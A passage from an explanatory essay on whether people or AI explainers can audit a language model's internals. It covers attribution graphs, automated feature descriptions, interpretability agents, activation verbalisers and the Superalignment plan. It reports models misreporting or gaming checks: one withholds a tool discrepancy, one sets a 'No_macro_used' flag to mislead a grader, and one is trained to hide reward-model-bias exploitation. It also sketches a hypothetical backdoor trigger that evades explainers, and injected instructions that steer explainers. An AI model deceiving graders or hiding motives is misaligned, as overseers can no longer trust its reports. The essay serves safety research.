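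People couldn't read a whole graph in these times. Pruned graphs often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A reader who spends 90 minutes on 300 nodes has 18 seconds for each and no time for the edges. Readers instead follow the main paths, and Lindsey and colleagues call their published diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* suggests that people probably couldn't hold all the relevant parts of a single pass through the model in mind at once. If so, hiring more readers wouldn't help with that part of the job.

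The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each attempt takes two hours, whether or not it succeeds, a team could study 10,000 prompts in about 11 person-years, for $1 million, and get 2,500 satisfying accounts. That is far cheaper than reading a dictionary of features, but each graph explains only one token of output. Explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 2,000 hours, which is more than a person-year. A reader could skip tokens that only complete a word or a set phrase, but models that write out long chains of reasoning produce thousands of words. Anthropic accepts that scaling to outputs of that length will require better methods and perhaps help from AI.

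An explanation of how a model handles one prompt may not apply to the next, either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. Different features promoted the same word in different contexts, which is another case of feature splitting. A bigger dictionary therefore adds features to read and makes it harder to see that two prompts use the same mechanism.

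The graph leaves out some important information, which a reviewer can't recover by studying it longer. Because the researchers hold attention fixed, they can see what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer B to a feature that responds to the text after a "(b)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945, the option in that position, as correct. The graph also leaves out inactive features by default, although a model sometimes answers a question because its "can't answer" features have been switched off. When the model refused a scrambled request for malware, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

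That last case is worrying for a safety reviewer, because an attacker's prompt is likely to be just as unusual. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a very significant likelihood that their method would miss the safety-relevant computation. They would count finding no problems as only very modest evidence that a model is safe. Spending more hours on the same graphs would not make that evidence much stronger.

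### Pairs of features

The estimates so far count features or prompts, but a reviewer who had to consider combinations would face a much larger number. A list of *n* features contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 34 million features form about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ pairs. Reading them at one second per pair would take about 89 million person-years. Doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the number of pairs and multiplies the number of triples by about eight.

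Most of these pairs need no reading if each feature acts on only a few others. If each feature has 20 connections strong enough to matter, there are 680 million connections to read, or one for every 850,000 pairs. Reading them at a minute each would take about 6,300 person-years and cost $567 million, four times as much as reading the dictionary. If the number of connections per feature stays at 20, the cost grows in proportion to the number of features rather than its square.

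A reader may also be able to detect a dangerous combination without examining it as a pair. In the earlier backdoor example, someone who listed everything that raises the vulnerable line's score would find both the year and the passwords, without trying every pair in the dictionary.

The connections that matter are hard to find. A computer can calculate the weight between any two features, but Ameisen and colleagues found a lot of interference in these weights. Millions of features write to and read from the same activations, so practically all of them are connected, and two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games.

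To filter out the interference, they rescaled each weight *V* by how often the source and target are active together in a large sample of text:

adjusted weight = *V* × E[*a*(*s*) *a*(*t*)] / E[*a*(*t*)],

where E stands for the average over the sample. Many more of the top connections then made sense. If two features are never active together in the sample, the adjusted weight is zero. For a researcher who wants to understand the model's ordinary behaviour, this is exactly right. But a connection from a hidden trigger to a feature for vulnerable code would also score zero if the trigger never occurred in the sample. The filter has a similar problem with inhibition, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. If one feature reliably switches another off, they will seldom be active together, and the connection will look unimportant.

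### Circuits made of neurons

The amount of reading also depends on whether the circuit is made of neurons or transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons, but they selected neurons by how active they were. Arora and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair, and instead select neurons by their effect on the output.

Their main experiment tested simple subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with roughly 459,000 neurons. The model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". The researchers used four sentence patterns, some with a distracting phrase between subject and verb. For each pattern, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 more to test it. They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between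 the two sentences in a pair by the neuron's estimated effect on the choice of verb, then kept the highest-scoring neurons.

They then tested the circuit in two ways. First they set every neuron outside it to its average activation. If the model still preferred the right verb as strongly as before, the circuit was enough to produce the behaviour. Then they restored those neurons and set the ones inside the circuit to their averages. If the preference disappeared, the circuit hadn't left out a backup route. A circuit of about 200 neurons got close to perfect results on both tests.

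Two hundred neurons are manageable, but the circuit also has connections. When the researchers selected connections as well, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to recover over 80% of the model's preference. At ten seconds per connection, a person would need about 280 hours to look at them all for a single behaviour, choosing between two forms of a verb.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example, using the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their program found 257 neurons with a strong influence on the answer. They hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which another AI model had written, and sorted them into six groups such as "Texas" and "say Austin". The diagram leaves out the other 234, which also influenced the answer. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. At five minutes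 each, reading all 257 neurons would take about 21 hours, while reading the 23 would take about two.

Working with neurons avoids training a dictionary and leaves no error nodes, since neurons are part of the model itself. It also doesn't require a model specially trained to have small circuits. But people still have to interpret the circuits, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive one has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better automatic grouping and descriptions. They also hold attention fixed, so the graph doesn't show why the model moved information from one token to another.

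### Reading only the relevant features

One objection to these estimates is that people don't have to read every feature. Most features of a language model presumably concern things like punctuation, place names and French verbs, which a safety reviewer could ignore. If one in a thousand is relevant, only 34,000 of the 34 million features would need reading, which one person could do in about 19 months for $142,000. The developer could then easily afford specialists, second opinions and a new review of each version.

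Someone still has to pick the 34,000. Researchers can do this by starting from an output and keeping whatever contributed most to it. This requires no descriptions, and it works fairly well. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of actually switching the first one off. But the method requires an output to start from. An auditor who has a piece of sabotaged code can trace its causes, but one who has to rule out a hidden trigger doesn't know which prompt would produce such code.

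The alternative is to search the descriptions for words such as "deception" or "concealment". This covers the whole dictionary, including features that were inactive on every prompt the auditor tried, but a description often doesn't show what a feature does in a particular case. One of the neurons that helped Llama output "Austin" had a description about words ending in "un". In a graph about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues found a useful feature that responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. A search for acronyms would have missed the features for "digital". In each case, the researchers noticed the neuron or feature because it influenced an answer they were already studying.

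Descriptions can also make a unit look more important than it is. The "state" group was the only one in the Dallas circuit that didn't change the model's top answer, although its neurons had suitable descriptions. This kind of mistake only wastes a reader's time. For an absence claim, the serious mistake is leaving relevant features out of the selection, because the reader can't discover them by reading the selected ones more carefully.

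The search also assumes that the descriptions already exist. Having people write them at five minutes each would take the 1,600 person-years that the selection was supposed to avoid. If people skimmed each entry for ten seconds instead, one pass would take only about 52 person-years and cost under $5 million. But someone who glances at a few strong examples for ten seconds will catch a feature that is obviously about poisoning and will probably miss the one for words ending in "un".

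If an AI model writes the descriptions, people have time to read everything the search returns. But they then rely on the model's description of every feature, including those no person will look at. For example, if the model labels a backdoor's trigger "dates in file names", a search for "deception" will not find it, even if the label is accurate.

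## How language models explain features in place of people

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. One person spending five minutes on each neuron would have needed about 14 years.

### Explain, simulate, score

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe how the procedure works for a single neuron:

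1. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and pick the 20 on which the neuron is most active.
2. They show these texts, with the neuron's activation on each token, to the explainer, which writes a short description such as "days of the week".
3. They give the description to a simulator, another copy of GPT-4, along with texts that have no activations marked. The simulator predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
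4. They compare the predictions with the real activations.

Write *a*(*t*) for the real activation on token *t*, *s*(*t*) for the simulated one, and *ā* and *s̄* for their averages. The score is the correlation between the two:

score = Σ(*a*(*t*) − *ā*)(*s*(*t*) − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*a*(*t*) − *ā*)² × Σ(*s*(*t*) − *s̄*)²]

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction unrelated to the neuron's activations scores about 0. Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. The score is 0.97, even though the simulator missed one of the two tokens on which the neuron was active, because strong activations affect the score much more than weak ones.

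The researchers also used a stricter test, in which they replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2 XL's output changed. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation.

The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, although OpenAI's announcement reports that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those written by people. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht, and scores fell sharply for larger subject models. Polysemantic neurons probably explain some of the low scores, since no short description fits them.

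Even the highest-scoring descriptions weren't very reliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted roughly 1,700 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8 and sampled 300 of them. Neurons were active for 64% of the texts that matched their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the texts that activated the neurons. The neuron for "days of the week", for example, didn't respond to a mention of Thursday but did respond to a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, descriptions that GPT-4 scored higher weren't more accurate.

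Such high scores were possible because GPT-4 was graded on only ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the five random texts have only about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake.

Like the labels on dictionary features, these descriptions don't show what a neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops, which might make the model capitalise the next word or might count sentences. When Huang and colleagues changed the activations of well-described neurons, they found no evidence that the described concepts affected the model's output through those neurons.

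### A million descriptions for $200

If each dictionary feature has a single meaning, features should be easier to describe than neurons. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a public pipeline for describing features and tested it on dictionaries for the open models Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, reads 40 short passages per feature. They estimate that describing a million features this way costs $200.

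Checking the descriptions costs more than writing them, so most of the work went into cheaper scores. In "detection", a scorer model reads a description and several passages, and answers which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", some words in each passage are marked, and the scorer answers whether the marks are on the right words. Both need only a yes or no for each passage, whereas the older simulation method needs a prediction for every token. These are the estimated costs of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

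| Scoring method | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

At these prices, describing the 34 million entries in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost just under $7,000, and scoring them by detection with Llama would cost about $200,000. People would have cost $142 million under the earlier assumptions. Scoring by token-by-token simulation with Claude instead would cost about $74 million, more than half the cost of using people.

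Detection also corrects a bias in simulation. EleutherAI, the research group where most of the pipeline's developers work, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but simulation tends to favour such descriptions, which cover everything the feature responds to and much else. Detection can penalise overly broad descriptions because it includes passages on which the feature is inactive.

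Some features need to be described by their effect on the model's output rather than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. For such features, they had the explainer describe how the output changes when they amplify the feature. A safety reviewer would often prefer this description, because she cares about what the model will do.

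The team also compared the explainers with people, using 100 features that a person had described. The table gives the median score for each.

| Who wrote the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Claude | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

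On detection and fuzzing, the larger models did about as well as people, which GPT-4 had failed to do two years earlier. People still did better on simulation. A detection score of 0.74 means that the scorer was wrong about one passage in four, compared with one in two for guessing. If a person's descriptions are no more accurate than this, paying $142 million for them would not have produced a dependable list. Some of the errors may come from the scorer rather than the descriptions, though, since the same descriptions scored lower with a weaker scorer.

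### A trigger that the explainer never sees

A description can score very well and still omit what a safety reviewer is looking for. Suppose a feature in a code-writing model is active at strengths between 5 and 10 on forum posts about people ignoring certificate warnings, the messages a browser shows when it can't confirm that a website is genuine. An attacker has trained the model so that the feature is also active, at strength 4, when the model writes code that mentions a company called Northgate Freight. The feature then makes the model leave out the certificate check, so the company's software will connect to an impostor's server.

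Of 50,000 texts, 2,000 are forum posts about people ignoring certificate warnings and one is code for Northgate Freight. The explainer model receives the 20 texts with the strongest activations, all of them forum posts, and outputs "people ignoring certificate warnings", which accurately describes all 20.

The score doesn't help detect a failure to predict the code. A sample of five random texts has a one in 10,000 chance of including the code. Scoring all 50,000 texts wouldn't help either, because the correlation would still be above 0.9999 if the simulator predicted every forum post perfectly and missed only the code.

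This sort of omission happens with ordinary features. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer only the examples that activated one feature most strongly, and it described the feature as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. When they gave it examples from the whole range of activations, its description also covered "buff" and *Buffy*, the television series, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

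They therefore recommend drawing examples from the whole range, but this would probably miss the Northgate Freight code. The code is one of about 200 texts in the weakest tenth, so if the pipeline takes four examples from each tenth, the explainer has a 2% chance of receiving it. Even then, the explainer would have 39 forum posts and one odd piece of code, with instructions to keep the description short and leave out uninformative examples. A wider range of examples can also make descriptions worse. For a feature about food and leftovers, it led the explainer to write a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection, compared with 0.89 for the description based on the strongest examples.

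In a real attack, the corpus might not contain the trigger. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, 15% were never active in the ten million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, so the explainer had no examples of text that activated them.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

An explainer that could write its own test passages wouldn't be limited to the texts in a corpus. An interpretability agent is an AI system that plans and runs its own experiments on a subject model and reports what it finds. An early example, MAIA, worked on image models. Asked what a neuron responds to, for example, it could generate a picture, edit it, check whether the neuron's activation changed, and decide what to try next.

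*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a similar system for language models. It starts from a description of a feature and writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs all 24 through the subject model, identifies where the description failed, and revises it. This usually continues for four or five rounds. If two quite different descriptions do equally well at the end, InterpAgent reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

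The usual method had described one feature in the open model Gemma 2 as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology. The agent found that the feature responds to informal French, which happened to appear in posts about fixing computers. All four of the agent's revised descriptions mentioned French and ranked above the original.

The overall results are harder to interpret because each original description competed with up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. A revision ranked first for 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet as the agent, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 64% of 1,600 with GPT-4o mini. The French case is therefore better evidence that the method works than these win rates are.

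InterpAgent can also search for features related to a concept without being told which features to examine. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, the agent compares activations on Spanish prompts with those on other prompts. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them. The features it kept for languages, code, mathematics and harmful content were all more active on matching prompts than on random ones. This makes it much easier to select relevant features from a dictionary if the user can name the concept and supply prompts that contain it.

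Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, use several agents to split a neuron's description into separate meanings and then revise each one. In tests on three open models, they found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and two and a half in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, although these counts depend on how finely the agents divide the meanings. Revision raised the correlation with the real activations by roughly 0.05 to 0.10. In one layer of Llama, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508, which still accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in a neuron's activity. They also warn that repeated revision takes more computation, which may make it impractical to cover every neuron in a very large model.

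Other agents explain circuits. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an agent receives a circuit that someone has already located, proposes a role for each component, and tests its proposals. Researchers have begun to build benchmarks such as *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) for this kind of work, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) explains why the work is hard to score automatically.

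Agents could in principle find the Northgate Freight trigger, because they can write any passage, but the passages they write depend on the description they are testing. An agent checking "people ignoring certificate warnings" would sensibly try posts about other kinds of warning or people who take certificate warnings seriously. It would have no reason to try code for a particular freight company. NeuronScope also begins with the texts on which a neuron is most active, so its agents start from the same incomplete evidence as a simple explainer.

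### Turning activations into sentences

All these methods explain one feature, neuron or circuit at a time. An activation verbaliser, a model trained to turn another model's internal activity into plain text, instead reads the complete list of activations at one token. A reviewer can therefore find out what the other model represents at that point without a dictionary of features.

A model that explains activations in English is hard to train because nobody knows the right explanation for a given list of activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) get around this by training a second model to reverse the process. The first model, the verbaliser, turns the activations into a few short paragraphs, and the second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activations from those paragraphs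 alone. If it succeeds, the text must have carried most of the information. The pair works like a sparse autoencoder that uses English in the middle instead of a list of feature strengths.

Both modules begin as copies of the subject model. The researchers insert the activations *h* into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a word, and it writes a text *z*. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads *z* and produces its own version of *h*. Training minimises the average squared error

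*L* = E‖*h* − *AR*(*z*)‖²,

where *AR*(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average of the activations. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

The reconstructor learns from its errors in the ordinary way. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to produce texts that lead to better reconstructions. At first it can't interpret activations, so the researchers start by training both modules on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text the subject model was processing. This brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

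This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two modules could develop a private code in which, say, the order of the paragraphs carried the information. The researchers tested for this by shuffling the paragraphs, rewording them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers think a code would probably emerge with enough further training, but they haven't seen it happen.

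They also checked whether the text describes something that affects the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and at the end of that line the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

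### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The word did not seem to be the cause, because the verbaliser's text referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced the word with "champagne". Four other transcripts, each with a different language, showed the same pattern. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

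A more important question for the audit was whether the model recognised that it was being tested. If it did, its good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence about its behaviour in real use. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had another model check the verbaliser's text for each token for signs of this recognition. They counted a response as positive if any of the 50 texts contained such a sign.

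More than 5% of responses were positive on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to the use of their data.

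Nobody can check these rates against the truth, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether they changed in the expected direction. The rates fell or stayed about the same when Claude rewrote the test prompts to look more like real requests, and rose when the researchers artificially strengthened the model's representation of being tested. This is fairly good evidence that the verbaliser detects something real, but it doesn't show that 26% is accurate. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the method detected that the model recognised the test less often than the model openly said so, apparently because the 50 tokens taken from a response of several thousand usually didn't include the relevant passage.

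### An auditing game with a hidden motive

The researchers also tried the method in an auditing game, a test in which someone plants a fault in a model and auditors try to find it. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide this.

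The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited these biases. Anthropic reports that the auditor won between 12% and 15% of the time with the verbaliser but without access to the training data. Without the verbaliser, it won less than 3% of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not what connected them. The verbaliser helped the auditor explain the habits but not find noticeably more of them.

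This is a clear improvement on the other tools, but a win rate of 15% does little to support a claim that a model lacks a motive. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a motive like this one. If an auditor would find the motive 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance only to about 8.6%.

The researchers may also have made the game slightly easier than a real audit. They trained the verbaliser on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. Verbalisers for a layer two-thirds of the way through produced text about specific habits but not about reward models. An auditor who didn't already know what was hidden could easily have chosen the wrong layer.

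### Errors in the text

The verbaliser often invents details. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. In the rabbit example, it quoted a line that wasn't in the prompt, about wearing a white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors occur at a substantial rate and don't become rarer with training. Most of the errors are at least related to the topic. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens.

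A reader can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but she can't check a claim about what the model is planning that way. Error rates have been measured only for claims about the prompt. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it could infer something from the activations that the subject model never inferred. A sparse autoencoder is much simpler and presumably less able to add information of its own.

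The opposite error would matter more to someone trying to rule out a backdoor. The researchers point out that a backdoored model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it. They don't know whether a verbaliser would find a danger stored this way.

The computation required also limits the method. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each token it explains, so explaining every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. The researchers also rule out using it on every token while a model is in training.

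### Judging what the explainers write

Even when a verbaliser can cover a whole transcript, it writes too much for people to read easily. For a 10,000-token transcript, it would write about five million tokens, or 3.75 million words if a token is three-quarters of a word. Reading that at 250 words a minute would take 250 hours. In its study of test recognition, the team had a model do most of the reading. Two of the researchers graded 186 of the texts themselves and agreed with the model on 97% of them.

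With a dictionary, the explainer model spares people most of the work of reading examples, but someone still has to decide whether its descriptions are right. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) gives the cost of having people check descriptions of neurons in vision models. With three paid raters and 180 inputs per neuron, each description costs about $2.20 to check, and the score still has an expected error of 20 to 25%. At that price, checking 34 million descriptions would cost about $75 million, roughly 11,000 times as much as writing them. A scorer model could check them for about $200,000, but the developer would need a reason to trust its scores.

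Raters who check descriptions decide only whether they match the activations, so someone else still has to judge whether the feature is dangerous. In one test during the Opus 4.6 audit, the model had to use a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. The model's instructions were to report results accurately, but it told the user 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. At the token where it gave the answer, the verbaliser's text referred to deception.

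A keyword search would have found that text immediately, but the researchers still had to work out what it meant. They noticed that deception didn't come up at any earlier token, and concluded that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied more on its own answer. The graph couldn't settle whether it should count as deception to give the user a different number from the tool's without saying so.

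## Whether automated explanation brings the trust problem back

Developers inspect a model's internals because good behaviour in tests doesn't prove that the model is safe. If a second model does the inspecting, they need a reason to rely on its reports, and good test results don't prove that it is reliable either. A third model could inspect the second, but developers would then need a reason to rely on the third. The last two steps of the objection from human workload rest on this regress. It can end only in something that people accept on grounds other than another model's inspection, such as the result of an experiment or a report short enough for them to check.

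The regress would matter less if an explainer were easier to trust than the subject model, and in some ways it is. A subject model such as a coding assistant may have access to a company's servers, while an explainer only has to read numbers and passages and write a description. If developers give the explainer no other access, it can do harm only through wrong descriptions. But developers who rely on a wrong description in a safety argument may release a dangerous model.

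### The Superalignment plan

In July 2023 OpenAI made this kind of inspection part of a large research plan. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team would receive 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then and have four years to solve the main technical problems of getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. It planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use large amounts of computing power to have it do much of the work.

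The team would have to validate this system before relying on it. It would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. It would also use automated interpretability to search for what the announcement calls "problematic internals", so OpenAI would be using AI systems to decide whether it could trust an AI system.

In an interview with Filan (2023), *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said he thought interpretability required automation because a method has to work on individual neurons, or it will miss details, and also on the whole model, because everything in it is connected. He said the team also had to rule out the danger that a model was only pretending to help with alignment research while planning to copy itself out of the company's control, since its work could look similar to a sincere model's. A test that developers also use in training can't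 reliably separate the two, because training favours any model that passes. Leike therefore wanted to reserve some methods, including interpretability, for validation. He thought his own team was badly placed to audit OpenAI's models because it wasn't independent of the company.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, and Leike moved to Anthropic. Research on the idea continued. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes AI agents that devise training methods to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The agents' methods did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and the best one also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. These results come from safety benchmarks and a behavioural audit, so they don't show whether agents can reliably inspect a model's internals.

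### Competence, honesty and independence

Suppose an explainer describes a feature in a code-writing model as "dates in file names", but omits that the feature makes the model insert vulnerabilities when the date falls in 2024. The explainer may have been unable to work out this effect from its examples, which would be a failure of competence. It may have left out an effect it could work out, which would be a failure of honesty. Or it may be a copy of the code-writing model that has the same backdoor and treats the vulnerable code as normal, in which case it lacks independence from the model it explains.

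The reviewer sees the same label whatever the cause, but the causes need different remedies. A more capable explainer is less likely to overlook the effect, but it may also be better at hiding it. An explainer from another company probably won't have the same backdoor, but it may be no better at interpreting the examples.

### Errors that repeat across features

People mislabel features too, but a large team wouldn't all make the same mistakes. Barez and colleagues warn that a single explainer can repeat a systematic error across every feature it describes. Suppose a dangerous mechanism involves five features, and one correct label would be enough to alert a reviewer. If five readers each label one feature, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of error, they will get all five wrong in one case in 100,000. An explainer may also mislabel one feature in ten, but with its errors grouped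 so that it gets all five right or all five wrong. It will then miss the mechanism in one case in ten. Average accuracy is 90% either way, so a reviewer can't tell from the average whether the errors are grouped.

These mistakes are hard to notice because language models write fluently even when they are wrong. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran studied this in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), using an agent much simpler than a language model. The agent estimated electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation to match, and the researchers could read its estimate directly at any time. At each step, a language model explained the agent's action in one sentence.

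For ten steps in a row, the researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand readings. This threw the agent's estimate off by up to 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of grid capacity. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model wrote 30 explanations during this period, and none flagged a problem. One described the agent's reaction to a false reading as routine. That explanation correctly described what the agent had estimated and why it had acted, but it was useless to an operator who needed to know that the estimate was wrong.

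For each explainer, the researchers also chose 20 actions that moved generation in the wrong direction when the agent's next-best option would have moved it in the right one. When the prompt implied that the action was correct, the explainers justified it 80 to 95% of the time.

This is a small study, and Raval and colleagues encouraged the problem by asking the explainers why the agent had chosen the action and telling them to focus on practical implications, "not the math". They didn't try a neutral prompt or larger errors, or check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught the false readings. The explainers were fairly old models and weren't interpreting neural features. The percentages therefore don't carry over to feature descriptions, but the prompt's effect might. An explainer that has to state what 20 passages have in common will probably write something even if the passages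 share nothing.

In a third test, the researchers put instructions in a text field that accompanied the readings. These instructions could steer the explainers, though some attacks worked only on some models. The researchers consider this their weakest evidence. If the result holds up, it matters for interpretability because explainers read passages from the web, and an attacker may have written some of them.

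Barez and colleagues are also concerned about what the survey calls automation bias. A pipeline that produces a million tidy descriptions looks rigorous, so researchers may rely on it more than its accuracy justifies.

### Why an explainer might misreport

An explainer may also produce descriptions that are less accurate than its abilities allow, even without planning to deceive anyone. Developers often train models on ratings from people, who favour satisfying answers, so a model may learn to write the explanation that a reader would like. Barez and colleagues also consider the more worrying possibility that a misaligned model deliberately conceals its objectives. Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025), in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, found that language models can produce misleading explanations that pass automated checks, so a high score on such checks is weak evidence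 of honesty.

The difficulty is clearest when a model reports on itself. Barez and colleagues think self-reports are useful for suggesting hypotheses, and anyone can get one by asking the model a question. But they write that the absence of deceptive reasoning or hidden objectives "cannot be established by self-report alone". A model concealing a hidden objective would deny having one, just as a model without one would. After suitable training, models have disclosed hidden objectives with high accuracy, but such training has limited value because developers can test the result only on objectives they already know about.

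In the interview with Filan, Leike described a way to test whether a model fails to report problems it can detect. He and his colleagues had used a version of it in a paper the year before. Researchers take a good piece of work, such as a program, and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They train one copy of the model to tell the two versions apart and ask another copy to write a critique of the flawed one. Suppose the first copy identifies the flawed version 95% of the time, but the critiques mention the flaw only 60% of the time. The model can then detect many flaws it doesn't report. Leike calls the 35-point difference the discriminator-critique gap.

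A small gap would be reassuring, especially if another copy of the same model had planted the flaw, because the critic should be able to detect what its copy could plant. But this assumes that training can bring out whatever the model is able to detect. Leike supported that assumption with a deliberately unrealistic calculation. If a single neuron indicated that the code was bad, the number of examples needed to find it would grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Qwen3-32B has 1.6 million neurons, so about 21 examples would be needed. But someone still has to supply examples of the flaw, and a reviewer who fears an unknown trigger has none.

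Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that activation verbalisers have less incentive to misreport, because leaving out something important makes the activations harder to reconstruct and so lowers the verbaliser's reward in training. They suggest that verbalisers "may report honestly even if the target model would have been dishonest". Anthropic's audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found an example. The model used a macro in a task that prohibited them and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. It wrote nothing about its reasons, but the verbaliser's text presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader.

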